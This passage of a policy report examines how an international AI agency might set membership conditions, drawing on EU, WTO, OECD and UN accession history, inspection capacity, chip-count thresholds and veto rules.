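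Mečiar did not give in, which is what the model predicts for a leader whose power depended on the practices the EU objected to. But in the 1998 election the opposition won enough seats to replace him. The new government reformed quickly, began talks in 2000 and joined on the same day as its neighbours. Voters had many other reasons to want Mečiar out of office, so the EU was not solely responsible for the change of government. Its influence on the speed of the reforms that followed is clearer.

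Latvia changed its policy on a single issue, citizenship, once EU membership could be only a few years away. After independence in 1991 it restricted citizenship for its large Russian-speaking minority, and for years, while membership was a distant hope, it resisted foreign advice to relax the rules. In 1998, after the EU had passed it over for the first round of membership talks, its parliament opened naturalisation to more people and made it easier for stateless children born in Latvia to become citizens. The reform was unpopular, but voters upheld it in a referendum by a fairly narrow margin.

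### Turkey

The same summit in 1993 offered Turkey closer cooperation and a customs union, but not membership. Turkey had been an associate of the European Community since the 1960s and had applied to join in 1987. The customs union took effect at the end of 1995 and gave Turkish factories much of the access to the European market that membership would have brought, which made full membership somewhat less valuable.

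The EU recognised Turkey as a candidate in December 1999, and Turkey then passed reforms that earlier governments had avoided. In 2002 parliament abolished the death penalty in peacetime and allowed broadcasting in Kurdish. In 2004 Turkey abolished its state security courts. Membership talks opened in October 2005.

Turkey's chance of joining then fell, in large part for reasons that had little to do with its reforms. Under their terms, the talks were open-ended and did not guarantee membership. France had already changed its constitution to require a referendum on future enlargements, and Germany's new chancellor, Angela Merkel, preferred a "privileged partnership". In 2006 the EU froze eight chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus, an EU member that Turkey does not recognise. France and Cyprus later blocked others. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and provisionally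 closed one, on science and research.

Reform in Turkey slowed after 2005 and later reversed. After an attempted coup in 2016, the government dismissed or jailed thousands of judges, soldiers and journalists. EU ministers said in 2018 that membership talks had come to a standstill, but nobody has formally ended them. By November 2026, Turkey was a candidate only on paper, according to the Croatian newspaper report *Izvješće EK o napretku aspiranata na članstvo u EU-u* (Vukadin, 2026).

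This pattern fits the model well, but as the chance of membership fell, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also became more powerful, and he had more to lose from independent courts in 2015 than in 2003. He might have turned against reform even if France and Germany had kept membership possible. But the EU lost its ability to punish him for doing so, because a government that does not expect to join has little to fear from a frozen negotiating chapter.

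### Candidates in late 2026

Four candidates are now moving quickly, and Montenegro, which began talks in 2012, is the closest to joining. By 19 November it had provisionally closed 25 of 33 negotiating chapters, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). Earlier that month, the Commission judged that Montenegro had met the benchmarks for all the rest, and it thinks the two sides could sign an accession treaty in June 2027. But every member state has to agree with this assessment, and Vukadin reports that Croatia does not. Montenegro could join in 2028, according to Tageblatt's *Montenegros EU-Beitritt rückt in greifbare Nähe* (2026).

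Albania opened all 33 negotiating chapters in little more than a year and had provisionally closed four by mid-October, as The Brussels Times' *Albania edges closer to EU membership with key policy chapter closed* (2026) reported. 24 ore's *Po japin rezultate me reformat* (2026) predicted that it would close five more by 15 December. To meet its goal of finishing by the end of 2027, Albania would then have to close the remaining 24 at two a month. Montenegro has closed chapters at about that pace since July, but after 14 years of talks.

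Moldova and Ukraine applied for membership in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each has opened four clusters, containing 24 chapters, and hopes to close all 33 chapters by the end of 2028. In late November Hungary was about to drop its objections to opening the last two clusters, according to Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026). The Commission considers Moldova's date realistic if it keeps up its current pace. It has told Ukraine to speed up rule-of-law reforms "urgently and significantly" and to meet the main requirements in the first half of 2027. Ukraine must do this before it can close chapters.

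Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably made membership more valuable to countries that fear Russia and made the EU more willing to admit them. Georgia also borders Russia and became a candidate in 2023, but a year later its government announced that it would put off membership talks until 2028. The EU wants Georgia to repeal laws that its ruling party has passed against foreign-funded organisations. A credible offer of membership does not persuade a government that sees the required reforms as a threat to its hold on power.

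### Membership in stages

Long waits weaken the incentive, so the EU has begun to give candidates some of the benefits of membership before they join. Since October 2025, banks in Albania, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia have been able to use the EU's system for cheap euro payments. Since January 2026, Ukrainians and Moldovans have paid no roaming charges when using their phones in the EU. The Commission's November 2026 package proposes more of this "gradual integration", along with accession roadmaps for the four leading candidates, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

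Some officials have discussed admitting new members without full veto rights at first. Another idea, nicknamed "reverse enlargement", was to let Ukraine join early with few rights and gain more as it reformed. The Commission's roadmap keeps Ukraine on the ordinary route, in which it must close every chapter before it joins.

Early benefits make the promise more believable, because voters can notice a cheaper phone bill long before there is an accession treaty. They also give the EU something to take away. But a candidate that gets most of what it wants early may lose interest in the rest, as Turkey may have done to some extent with its customs union. The EU would be wise to hold back the largest benefits, including voting rights and most of the budget money, until accession.

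### What could an AI agency offer?

An AI agency could not offer most countries anything nearly as valuable as EU membership. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said in November that the EU's shared economy had grown by more than €2 trillion since the 2004 enlargement, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro on track for EU membership by 2028, says Council president* (2026). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but even a fraction of it is far more than a new agency could promise.

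Chips and access to frontier models are the best rewards the agency could offer. Suppose membership would save a country $100 million a year compared with buying computing power elsewhere, and the country is 90% sure of being admitted if it complies. Its expected gain from complying is $90 million a year. That would outweigh a chip register that costs $10 million a year to run, but not a limit on training that costs the country's companies $300 million.

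The agency would also find it hard to make a credible threat to withhold membership. Slovaks knew in 1997 that the EU could manage without their country, but China and the United States would know that an AI agency could not manage without them. Each might expect the agency to admit it on easier terms in the end, as in the last row of the prosecutor example. The only reward large enough to persuade either is probably the other's restraint, which the agency cannot supply unless both join.

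An agency with a small reward should therefore ask most countries for little at first. It could realistically require a register, a few inspections and a duty to report large training runs, but not something like the EU's 33 chapters. The agency could also make the reward more certain with little effort, by publishing exact conditions and releasing chips automatically once inspectors confirmed that a country had met them. Governments would then not have to worry, as Turkey's did, that a member would invent a new objection.

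A more ambitious agency could rely on incentives that others offer. The Soviet Union made North Korea join the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it would supply reactors, and the EU could likewise require its candidates to join an AI agency. Montenegro and Albania would almost certainly agree, since one more treaty would add little to the body of EU law they already have to adopt. But the EU can only require this of countries that want to join it, and none of them is a leading developer of frontier AI. Large importers of chips, such as the Gulf states, would need a different incentive, perhaps in their trade or defence agreements with the United States.

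### The WTO, the OECD and the EU

In all three organisations, a single member can in practice keep an applicant out.

| | WTO | OECD | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Market access and trade reforms, negotiated with each applicant | Laws and policies in line with OECD standards | Democracy, a market economy and the whole acquis |
| Who judges | A working party of members | About 25 specialist committees, then the Council | The Commission assesses; member states decide |
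| Vote needed | Two-thirds on paper, consensus in practice | Unanimity | Unanimity, consent of the European Parliament and ratification by every member |
| Time taken | About ten and a half years on average | Almost seven years for Colombia, from the start of talks | Ten years for Poland and Croatia, from application; under three for Finland |
| Reward | Secure access to members' markets | Reputation with investors and a say in OECD standards | Single market, free movement, budget money and a vote on EU law |
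| Hold after entry | Dispute rulings and trade retaliation, though a loser can stall a case because the appeals tribunal has had no judges since 2020 | Follow-up reports and criticism from other members | Court rulings, fines, frozen funds and, in extreme cases, loss of voting rights |

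## What help do states need to meet the conditions?

A large reward can persuade a government to accept a condition, but some governments would still be unable to meet it. Suppose two countries join an AI agency and both miss the deadline for registering their chips. The first is hiding a data centre. The second has a customs service that records computer imports only by weight and value, so nobody knows how many AI chips the country has. Barring every late member from buying chips would put useful pressure on the first government, which could file an honest register immediately, but it would not give the second government the records it lacks.

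A lack of capacity can also look like a lack of will. Suppose again that membership is worth 10 to a government and that a serious attempt to comply costs 3. If inexperienced staff give the attempt only a 20% chance of passing inspection, the expected benefit is 2, so the government will not try. If training raises the chance to 80%, the expected benefit becomes 8 and the attempt is worthwhile.

The agency can offer help to find out whether a state is unable or unwilling to meet the conditions. A government that turns down free inspectors may fear spying, but it can no longer blame a shortage of inspectors for its failure to meet them.

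### What a small state would lack

| Missing | Purpose | Could outsiders supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Visit data centres and count chips | Yes, if national law lets them in |
| Model evaluators | Test models for dangerous abilities | Yes, and most countries would rarely need them |
| Drafters of AI law | Write reporting duties, powers of entry and penalties | They can write a bill, but parliament has to pass it |
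| Records of chips | File the first register and trace resales | Partly, from manufacturers' sales records |
| Secure facilities | Protect company secrets and inspection data | Yes, the agency could store the files itself |

A small country would also pay more for each chip it oversees. An office of 20 people at $50,000 each costs $1 million a year. That is 6% of the chips' value in a country with 500 H100s, which are worth about $16 million at 2025 prices, but only about 0.3% in a country with 10,000.

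### Easier terms and later deadlines at the WTO

The WTO has special entry terms for least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states with the weakest economies. According to *Accessions of Least Developed Countries*, members agreed in 2002 to restrain their demands on these applicants and allow them extra time, supported by action plans and technical help.

The WTO's *Accession of Least-Developed Countries* (2012) added numerical benchmarks to the WTO's 2002 guidelines. A least developed applicant must cap its tariffs on all farm products, at an average of 50%, and on 95% of other products, at an average of 35%. It does not have to open service sectors that no existing least developed member has opened.

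South Centre's *Operationalising the 2002 LDC Accession Guidelines* (2012) objects that existing least developed members had accepted much lighter commitments than applicants are asked to make. Their maximum farm tariffs averaged 76.1%, and they had set maximums on only 51.6% of other products. An applicant could therefore get easier terms than China did and still face stricter ones than equally poor members. An AI agency could avoid this by promising that no newcomer would face heavier obligations than existing members with a similar number of chips.

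Existing WTO members can also get more time. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, developing members choose which obligations to delay until they have had a transition period and outside help. One member has until December 2040 to meet the last of the obligations for which it needs aid, according to the WTO (2026).

Even with generous deadlines, members had asked for more time 364 times by early 2026, and three-quarters of the requests concerned duties that depended on aid, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* later put the overall rate of implementation at 89%. That figure comes from members' own notifications, which may differ from what happens at the border.

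Waiting for help also works badly when nobody funds the help. The WTO's fund for these customs reforms has received no new contributions for four years and can no longer finance grants, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF) Annual Report 2025* (2026). The WTO expects that more members may ask for extensions as a result.

The organisation's wider training budget has shrunk too. The WTO (2026) reports that it spent 9.8 million Swiss francs on technical assistance in 2025, 28% less than the year before, and that only 4% of this went to accessions. Divided equally among 22 applicants, the accession money would be about 18,000 francs each, excluding most staff costs. WTO staff gave Ethiopia much more than an equal share of their attention. They visited Addis Ababa four times and helped prepare the country's documents. By September, Ethiopia had answered more than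 200 questions and submitted over 50 legal texts.

China funds some of this help. It pledged $600,000 for 2025 to a programme for least developed countries and WTO applicants, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *China commits USD 600,000 to support WTO accession and least-developed countries* (2025). The programme includes internships at the WTO. In The Annapurna Express' *China commits USD 490,000 to support WTO accessions and least-developed countries*, China's commerce minister credits it with helping eight least developed countries join. Several of the eight had been negotiating since the 1990s, before the programme began in 2011, so it can explain only part of their success.

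### Larger budgets and legal help

The EU spends far more on its candidates. Its main pre-accession fund has €14.2 billion for the Western Balkans and Türkiye from 2021 to 2027, according to *Financing EU Enlargement* (Kelmendi, 2026). About 17% of this, or €2.4 billion, is for governance and adopting EU law. The largest share goes to energy, transport and the environment.

The EU has since added a €6 billion facility for the Western Balkans, two-thirds of it loans, and a €50 billion facility for Ukraine that also helps keep the state running during the war. Both make payments conditional on reforms. Kelmendi sees early signs that governments take more responsibility for their reforms under this system. But it does little for countries whose ministries cannot yet carry out the reforms, and Kelmendi finds that it mostly benefits the more advanced candidates.

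The IAEA and the OPCW offer help closer to what an AI agency would need to provide. Both help governments draft laws, and the OPCW has brought officials to The Hague to write bills with its lawyers. In 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS, a programme that began by helping seven countries, including Rwanda and Guatemala, strengthen the offices that account for their nuclear material. The IAEA's staff know what its inspectors will look for, so they can teach a small office to keep the right records from the start.

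But good legal advice does not guarantee that a parliament will pass the necessary law. After years of such help, many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack a complete law to implement it.

### Does the help last?

The best evidence comes from the European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*, an audit of a programme worth about €700 million between 2014 and 2020. The auditors studied 20 projects in six countries and found that courts were better run and laws had improved, but there was little fundamental change in the rule of law.

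Serbia's court reforms had mixed results. One project cut the backlog at 30 courts from about 1.4 million cases to 571,000. Over the same period, the government delayed constitutional changes meant to make judges more independent, and voters approved them only in January 2022. Judges and ministers could agree more easily on clearing old cases than on reducing politicians' influence over the courts.

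After Albania's parliament amended the constitution, EU money supported the vetting of more than 800 judges. Bosnia and Herzegovina's judicial council, by contrast, still relied heavily on donors after more than fifteen years of assistance and had not moved the project's employees into permanent posts.

National authorities had taken over only three of the sampled projects by the time of the audit. Some of the others were still running, so the final number may be higher, but most depended on continued EU support. Kelmendi reports another complaint that much of the technical assistance money goes back to the EU, leaving less to build up local institutions.

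Officials can also do well in training without their countries' reporting improving much. In 2025, 97% of participants passed the WTO's eight-week regional courses. Yet the countries that received assistance had an average of 25.77 overdue notifications each, compared with 26 in 2017–19. The WTO counted this as meeting its target of a decrease. The backlog might have grown without the training, but an AI agency should still judge its own courses by whether countries file accurate chip registers afterwards.

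### What have AI bodies promised?

More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and many have no facilities for testing whether models are safe, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025 as an annual two-day meeting, but gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. The dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is for exchanging ideas and has no inspectors or evaluators to lend.

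Camelli and de Mooij propose regional training centres, shared computing power and a voluntary trust fund. Voluntary funding can be unreliable, as the trade funds show. SUFE's *WTO members discuss Aid for Trade, technical assistance, LDC priorities* reports that in 2026 donors made first pledges of $37.9 million for a new phase of a fund for least developed countries. But contributions to the WTO's general training fund have fallen to 13% of their 2006–9 level. Donors now give more for purposes they choose, which lets them decide who is trained and in what subjects.

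An AI agency's funding would be more secure if it came from a compulsory source. If the agency's members sold $200 billion of AI chips a year, a 0.05% levy on those sales would raise $100 million, or $1 million for each of 100 countries.

The World AI Cooperation Organization also promises help with AI capacity. Its dues follow the Universal Postal Union's scale, which Magliveras notes has a separate class for the least developed members. But in early November 2026 its founding agreement did not yet have enough ratifications, so the organisation could not yet have provided any help itself.

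Much of this promised capacity would help countries use AI. Shared computers and training for programmers are valuable, but they do not provide a government with staff who can inspect a data centre. If a regional computing hub brings in several thousand chips, the host country will need more oversight.

### Inspectors as a service

Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency monitor companies for states that ask it to. One team of specialists could then serve dozens of countries, and a developing state could join cheaply. The state would still have to pass a short law that let inspectors enter buildings, required importers to report chips and punished obstruction, but the agency could supply a model text.

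When a country misses a deadline, lending it the agency's staff is also better than granting another extension. If the country had not trained its own inspectors after a year, the agency's inspectors could do the work until the country's were ready.

If the agency certified Malawi's oversight while the agency's own employees carried it out, it would be assessing its own work and would have a reason to overlook their mistakes. A separate team, or inspectors from another member's regulator, should therefore audit the service.

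States with leading developers would probably refuse an outside inspection service. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use a monitoring body to obtain a frontier laboratory's technology, and their scheme leaves direct contact with companies mainly to national regulators. The service would suit countries where inspectors would see a few university clusters and no valuable secrets. Permanent dependence on it may be acceptable for those countries, because a country with 200 chips does not obviously need its own AI inspectors in the way that Bosnia needs its own judicial institutions.

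Neighbouring countries could instead share a regulator. Six countries that each needed a $1 million office might run a joint one for $1.5 million, or $250,000 each. Six Caribbean states already share an aviation regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. But when a shared regulator falls short, every member is affected. In 2020 the United States found that the authority did not meet international standards and downgraded all six states. A regional AI regulator would therefore need the agency's inspectors as a backup.

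### Duties that grow with the number of chips

A country with few chips could also have lighter duties. It would file a register and accept visits, but would not need a licensing system or resident inspectors. To decide how few is few enough, the agency could ask how many chips it would take to finish a forbidden training run between two visits:

maximum chips = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds between visits)

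With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and H100s running at full speed, this gives:

| Time between visits | Maximum H100s in the country |
|---|---|
| 1 week | About 1,670 |
| 30 days | About 390 |
| 90 days | About 130 |
| 1 year | About 32 |

So a country visited once a year could have only about 32 H100s, fewer than many universities would want. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could have about 3,200. A stricter training limit therefore means a country can have far fewer chips if it is to keep light duties. The calculation cautiously assumes that every chip works on the same run without interruption, but it also optimistically assumes that inspectors would recognise an unfinished run.

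The main objection to lighter duties is that they would attract people who want to avoid the rules. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for their low taxes and light regulation. An AI developer could likewise move its chips to a country that inspectors seldom visit.

The agency could respond by making duties rise automatically with chip holdings. If a developer moved 5,000 chips to a country with 30, the country would face the same duties as any other with 5,030, so the developer would gain little from the move. The heavier duties should begin when someone orders the chips, because inspectors need time to prepare. Exporting members would report each large sale, and the agency would confirm that monitoring was ready before the chips left the factory. This would avoid a weakness of the IAEA's original small quantities protocols, which relied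 on countries to admit that they no longer qualified for lighter treatment.

Automatic increases would not help the agency find smuggled chips, and national totals would not reveal a developer that put 30 chips in each of 40 countries. Those 1,200 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days at full speed. The agency would have to count chips by owner and user as well as by country.

A sudden rise in its duties could also overwhelm a small government that had done nothing wrong. The agency could send its own inspectors and charge the data centre's owner for the inspections. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s cost about $156 million, so even $1 million a year for monitoring would add less than 1% of the purchase price each year.

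## Who decides on admission, and may they judge a state's politics?

A government can register every chip, pass the right laws and still fail to join, because the states voting on its application may want something else from it. Many existing members have disputes with an applicant that long predate its application, and they can use the vote to try to win those disputes.

### How voting rules create vetoes

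If an organisation admits members by unanimity, every incumbent has a veto. A consensus rule has much the same effect, since a single formal objection is enough to stop a decision. An applicant's chances then fall as the organisation grows. Suppose each of *n* members has the same chance *p* of objecting, whatever the others do:

chance of admission by unanimity = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member has a 2% chance of objecting:

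| Members | Chance of admission by unanimity | Chance with a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 36% | Over 99% |
| 150 | 5% | Over 99% |

Allied governments tend to object to the same applicants, so their decisions are not independent. This makes unanimity somewhat easier to reach than the table suggests, and a two-thirds majority harder.

An applicant may also have to win many votes. Even after an EU candidate has opened its negotiating clusters, member states have more than a hundred further chances to block it, according to *Hungary plans to withdraw its blockade of Ukraine's EU accession talks* (Marija, 2026). If each decision had a 1% chance of being blocked, a candidate would have a 37% chance of getting through a hundred decisions without delay.

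A veto lets an existing member demand concessions in return for its consent. Suppose an applicant values membership at 10, and three members in turn each demand that it give up something it values at 4. Each demand seems worth meeting when it comes, because the applicant cannot recover what it has already given up. It could end up giving up 12 to gain 10. An applicant that expects this may refuse the first demand or never apply.

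### Ten years of deadlock at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly admits new members by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Security Council recommends them, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a recommendation. During the early Cold War, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep out states friendly to the West. The United States and its allies kept out communist states, usually without a veto, by denying them a majority on the Council.

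In 1946 the United States proposed admitting all eight applicants together, and the Soviet Union insisted on judging each one separately. By the next year they had swapped positions. The Soviet Union would accept Italy and Finland only if the Council also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could legally make its vote to admit one state conditional on the admission of others. The Court said no, by nine votes to six, in *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948). Article 4 of the UN Charter sets five conditions: an applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so. The majority held that this list is complete, because members could otherwise invent new conditions almost without limit. They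 also held that members must consider each application on its own merits, so one state's entry cannot depend on another's.

The Court's opinion was only advisory, and it was easy to evade. The Court called the five conditions "very wide and very elastic", and it allowed members to weigh any political fact that they could connect with the conditions in good faith. It also accepted that nobody can control a government's private reasons for a vote, so it ruled only on the reasons that governments state. A government that would vote for Italy only if Bulgaria were admitted too could keep quiet about that and say that it doubted Italy was peace-loving.

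In 1952 ten of the UN Security Council's eleven members voted to admit Japan, Libya, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. The Soviet delegate vetoed all five, bringing the Soviet total to 55 vetoes, according to TIME's *united nations five more nyets*. The delegate repeated an offer to let in Western-backed applicants such as Austria, Ireland and Italy in exchange for five communist ones, and the Council refused.

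In 1949 the Assembly also asked the Court whether it could admit a state without the Council's recommendation, as recorded in the International Court of Justice's *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members* (1949). The Court said no the following year. Infoplease's *United Nations* lists only five states that joined between 1947 and the compromise in 1955: Yemen, Pakistan, Burma, Israel and Indonesia.

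By 1955 the deadlock was embarrassing the governments that maintained it. A US State Department paper warned that any member that seemed to be blocking an overall solution would earn the ill will of most of the others. Canada and 27 other states then proposed that the Council consider all 18 applicants that were not parts of divided countries, which left out Korea and Vietnam. The Assembly agreed by 52 votes to 2.

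The United Nations yearbook for 1955 shows that the deal nearly collapsed. On 13 December the Republic of China, whose government in Taiwan then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia. The Soviet Union vetoed the 13 non-communist applicants on the list, as well as South Korea and South Vietnam, which the Republic of China had tried to add. Only Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were left, and the Council rejected them too. The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew his objections and proposed the same list without Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved these 16 states, and the Assembly admitted them that evening. Japan was admitted in 1956 and Mongolia in 1961.

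The Council and the Assembly formally complied with the 1948 opinion by voting on each state separately. But New Zealand's delegate had reminded the Council that no candidate was likely to get in without an understanding that covered them all. Australia's delegate admitted that the plan rested on political necessity, not principle. Most states had opposed package deals for years, and accepting one increased the UN's membership from 60 to 76 in a day.

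An AI agency divided between American and Chinese camps might also have to admit states in balanced groups. This would be unfair to an applicant like Japan, which met the conditions but had to wait because of a dispute over Mongolia. It would still be better than ten years in which inspectors couldn't visit either side's allies.

### What incumbents have asked for

North Macedonia has had to make concessions for admission to international organizations more than once. It became an EU candidate in 2005 under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, blocked the start of membership talks because it wanted the country to change its name. Greece also kept it out of NATO in 2008. In 2011 the International Court of Justice ruled, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece's objection at NATO had broken a 1995 agreement between the two countries.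 The Court declined to order Greece to act differently in future, and the country remained outside NATO.

In 2018 Greece and Macedonia agreed on the name North Macedonia, which cleared the way for the country to join NATO in March 2020. But in October 2019 France blocked the opening of EU talks because it wanted to reform the enlargement process first, and in late 2020 Bulgaria blocked them over its shared history with North Macedonia and the origins of the Macedonian language. Under a compromise in 2022, North Macedonia would add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The government elected in 2024 refused to make this change without a guarantee that no further demands would follow. This is a reasonable request after changing the country's name, but no EU member can waive the other 26 members' vetoes.

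Hungary's dispute with Ukraine is harder to judge, because protection of minorities is one of the EU's Copenhagen criteria. Ukraine has a Hungarian minority in its western region of Transcarpathia, and European legal experts had also criticised parts of its language laws. But Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for 16 years, opposed Ukrainian membership more generally. His successor, Péter Magyar, took office in 2026 and has allowed the talks to advance in stages:

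| Date in 2026 | What Hungary did |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Let the first negotiating cluster go ahead after Ukraine promised to change its laws on the minority's rights |
| July | Let the second cluster open |
| 13 October | Let two more open after a further agreement on the minority |
| Late October | Still refused to open the last two |
| 20 November | Dropped its objection to the last two |

Magyar linked the June decision directly to Ukraine's promises on language, education, culture and political rights, according to Xinhua's *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026) reported that a deal on the minority also preceded the October decision. But Hungary held back the last two clusters even though Ukraine had changed its minority-language rules, according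 to Zoria's *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (2026).

All 27 EU ambassadors agreed on 20 November to open these clusters, but governments still had to set a date for the formal opening, according to Moldova Suverană's *PAS IMPORTANT PENTRU PARCURSUL EUROPEAN AL R. MOLDOVA ȘI UCRAINEI*. Moldova also had to wait, because the EU had linked its progress to Ukraine's. Other members may now make their own demands. Marija reports that Poland and France have pressed for limits on Ukrainian farm products, which the European Commission has proposed.

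At the WTO, Georgia used its veto against Russia, a much more powerful neighbour. Russia had banned Georgian wine and mineral water in 2006, and after a war in 2008 it recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent. Georgia demanded to know what goods were crossing the border between Russia and these regions. In November 2011, Switzerland brokered a deal for a private company to monitor the trade. Georgia dropped its objection and Russia joined in August 2012, but the two governments did not finish signing contracts with the company until 2018. Georgia should have insisted that monitoring begin before it gave up its veto.

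Israel raised its objection to Indonesia at the OECD much earlier. Indonesia had no diplomatic relations with Israel when the OECD opened talks in February 2024. That April, Israeli media reported a letter in which the OECD's secretary-general told Israel that Indonesia would have to establish relations with every member before it could join. Indonesia denied that it planned to recognise Israel, but in May 2025 its president said it would do so once Israel recognised a Palestinian state. Indonesia could therefore satisfy all its review committees and still need a change in Middle Eastern politics to join, even though the OECD has said that bilateral issues should not hold up its accession.

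Georgia's demand concerned trade, which the WTO regulates, but the wording of North Macedonia's constitution has little to do with whether the country can apply EU law. Such demands would be more dangerous in an AI agency, because an applicant's data centres would go uninspected while two governments argued about history.

### How much does political alignment matter?

These disputes might be unusual, but Christina Davis and Meredith Wilf found a wider pattern in entry to the WTO and its predecessor. Countries were more likely to join if their foreign policies resembled those of existing members (*Joining the Club*, 2017). Davis and Wilf argue that governments are keener to apply when existing members are friendly to them, and that members are keener to admit friendly governments.

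Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) extends the argument to many other organisations. It builds on her research with Tyler Pratt, which covers 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. Their statistical model estimates whether economic interests or geopolitical alignment better explains each membership decision. Geopolitical alignment was the better explanation for nearly half of the decisions, although all the organisations had an economic purpose.

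That does not mean members rejected half of all applicants for political reasons, because the data include states that never applied, and a government may choose not to apply to an organization of its rivals. Allies also tend to trade more and have similar laws, so it is hard to separate the effect of alliances from that of shared interests. Even so, an AI agency whose members could choose freely would probably begin as a group of allies, whatever its treaty's terms on openness.

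### Should an AI agency require democracy?

The EU and the Council of Europe require new members to respect democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The OECD looks for countries that are "like-minded". The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention set no conditions on how a state governs itself. North Korea joined the NPT as a dictatorship, and Syria joined the convention during a civil war, weeks after a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

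Russia shows the difference between these approaches. The OECD opened membership talks with Russia in 2007. It suspended them in March 2014, as Russia was seizing Crimea, and ended them on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither decision depended on what OECD committees had found in Russian law. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022. But Russia remained a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and still had to accept inspections. In 2023 the other parties voted it off the convention's executive council, which reduced its influence but left its duties under the convention unchanged.

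An agency has good reasons to consider a state's politics before giving it AI. A government can use AI to recognise protesters' faces, read private messages and censor criticism at a scale that human police could not manage. If the agency rewarded members with chips or powerful models, it could help a dictator do this, and inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would not notice.

Members would also need to trust one another with secrets, because a safety test may reveal how to get past a model's safeguards and a security audit may reveal how to steal the model. A government with independent courts and a free press might find it harder to misuse this information or hide a project, because whistleblowers could turn to the courts or the press. O'Keefe adds that starting with democracies is practical because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value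 of the semiconductor supply chain, and many of them already coordinate export controls.

Governments with similar politics may still agree on very little. GPPi reports that American officials saw the Council of Europe's AI convention as a way for like-minded democracies to agree on how states should use AI, and as a tool in the contest with China. But these democracies disagreed about regulating private companies, and American negotiators pressed for a treaty covering only public uses of AI. European governments accepted a looser text in the hope that more countries would join. Leaving China out did not produce strict rules for AI developers.

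The case for purely technical conditions is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's political system. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen does the same harm whether or not it was built in a democracy. Democracies can be careless too. The United States still has no federal law that requires developers to have their models checked before release. A test of democracy would admit the United States immediately and exclude China, although inspectors need to see data centres in both.

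O'Keefe leaves open whether his coalition should admit only democracies. He concedes that the coalition would be "seriously weakened" without China if China succeeds in its effort to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

Political conditions are also less stable than technical ones. A country can elect an authoritarian government and lose its standing as a democracy while its data centres stay the same. If the agency then expelled the country, inspectors would lose access just as other governments became more worried about it.

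The agency should therefore use technical conditions to decide who joins and whom it inspects. Suppliers could apply political conditions to the benefits that a government might misuse. For example, a member could refuse to sell face-recognition systems to a police force that used them against protesters, while that country's chips remained on the register. The main objection is that membership would give repressive governments some prestige and a vote. This is a real drawback, but parties to the NPT have accepted it for decades to have inspectors in those countries.

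China would probably not open its data centres if the agency then denied it test results that every democracy could see. A reciprocity rule would be easier to defend. Any member could see confidential results about a particular danger if it had submitted equivalent results from its own developers. The most sensitive details, such as working methods for defeating a safeguard, could stay with the agency's staff.

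### Limiting the veto

The simplest remedy is to publish exact conditions. The term "peace-loving" in Article 4 of the UN Charter let governments vote as they liked, while a rule that a state must register every cluster above a certain size leaves them much less to interpret. Vetoes continued even after the Court ruled that Article 4's list of conditions was complete, so an agency would also need to change who judges whether a state has met the conditions and what happens when a member objects anyway.

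Inspectors could judge whether an applicant has met every condition. If they found that it had, it would become a member after 60 days unless two-thirds of the existing members voted to reject the finding. A hostile government would have to persuade many others to block an applicant, instead of just withholding its own consent. The WTO has a stronger version of this rule for trade disputes, in which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Inspectors can make mistakes, so a member that disputes their facts should be able to ask a panel of outside experts to check them.

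An ordinary two-thirds vote would also have helped in the disputes over North Macedonia, Ukraine and Russia, as long as the other members had not sided with the objector out of solidarity. In an agency of 150 members, blocking an applicant would take 51 votes. In 2024 Germany and Slovenia suggested that the EU use majority votes for the intermediate steps of membership talks and keep unanimity for the final decision. This would remove most of the hundred or so opportunities for a veto, but every member would have to agree to the change, including those that benefit from their vetoes.

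Members must also be willing to use a majority rule. WTO members have one for admissions but wait for consensus anyway. An AI agency could prevent this by requiring its chair to call a vote by a fixed date.

If members had to give their reasons in writing when they objected to an applicant, they could still hide their real motives, but inspectors could check any factual claim, such as that the applicant has hidden a data centre. If a member said only that it needed more time, the others could judge for themselves whether that was its real reason.

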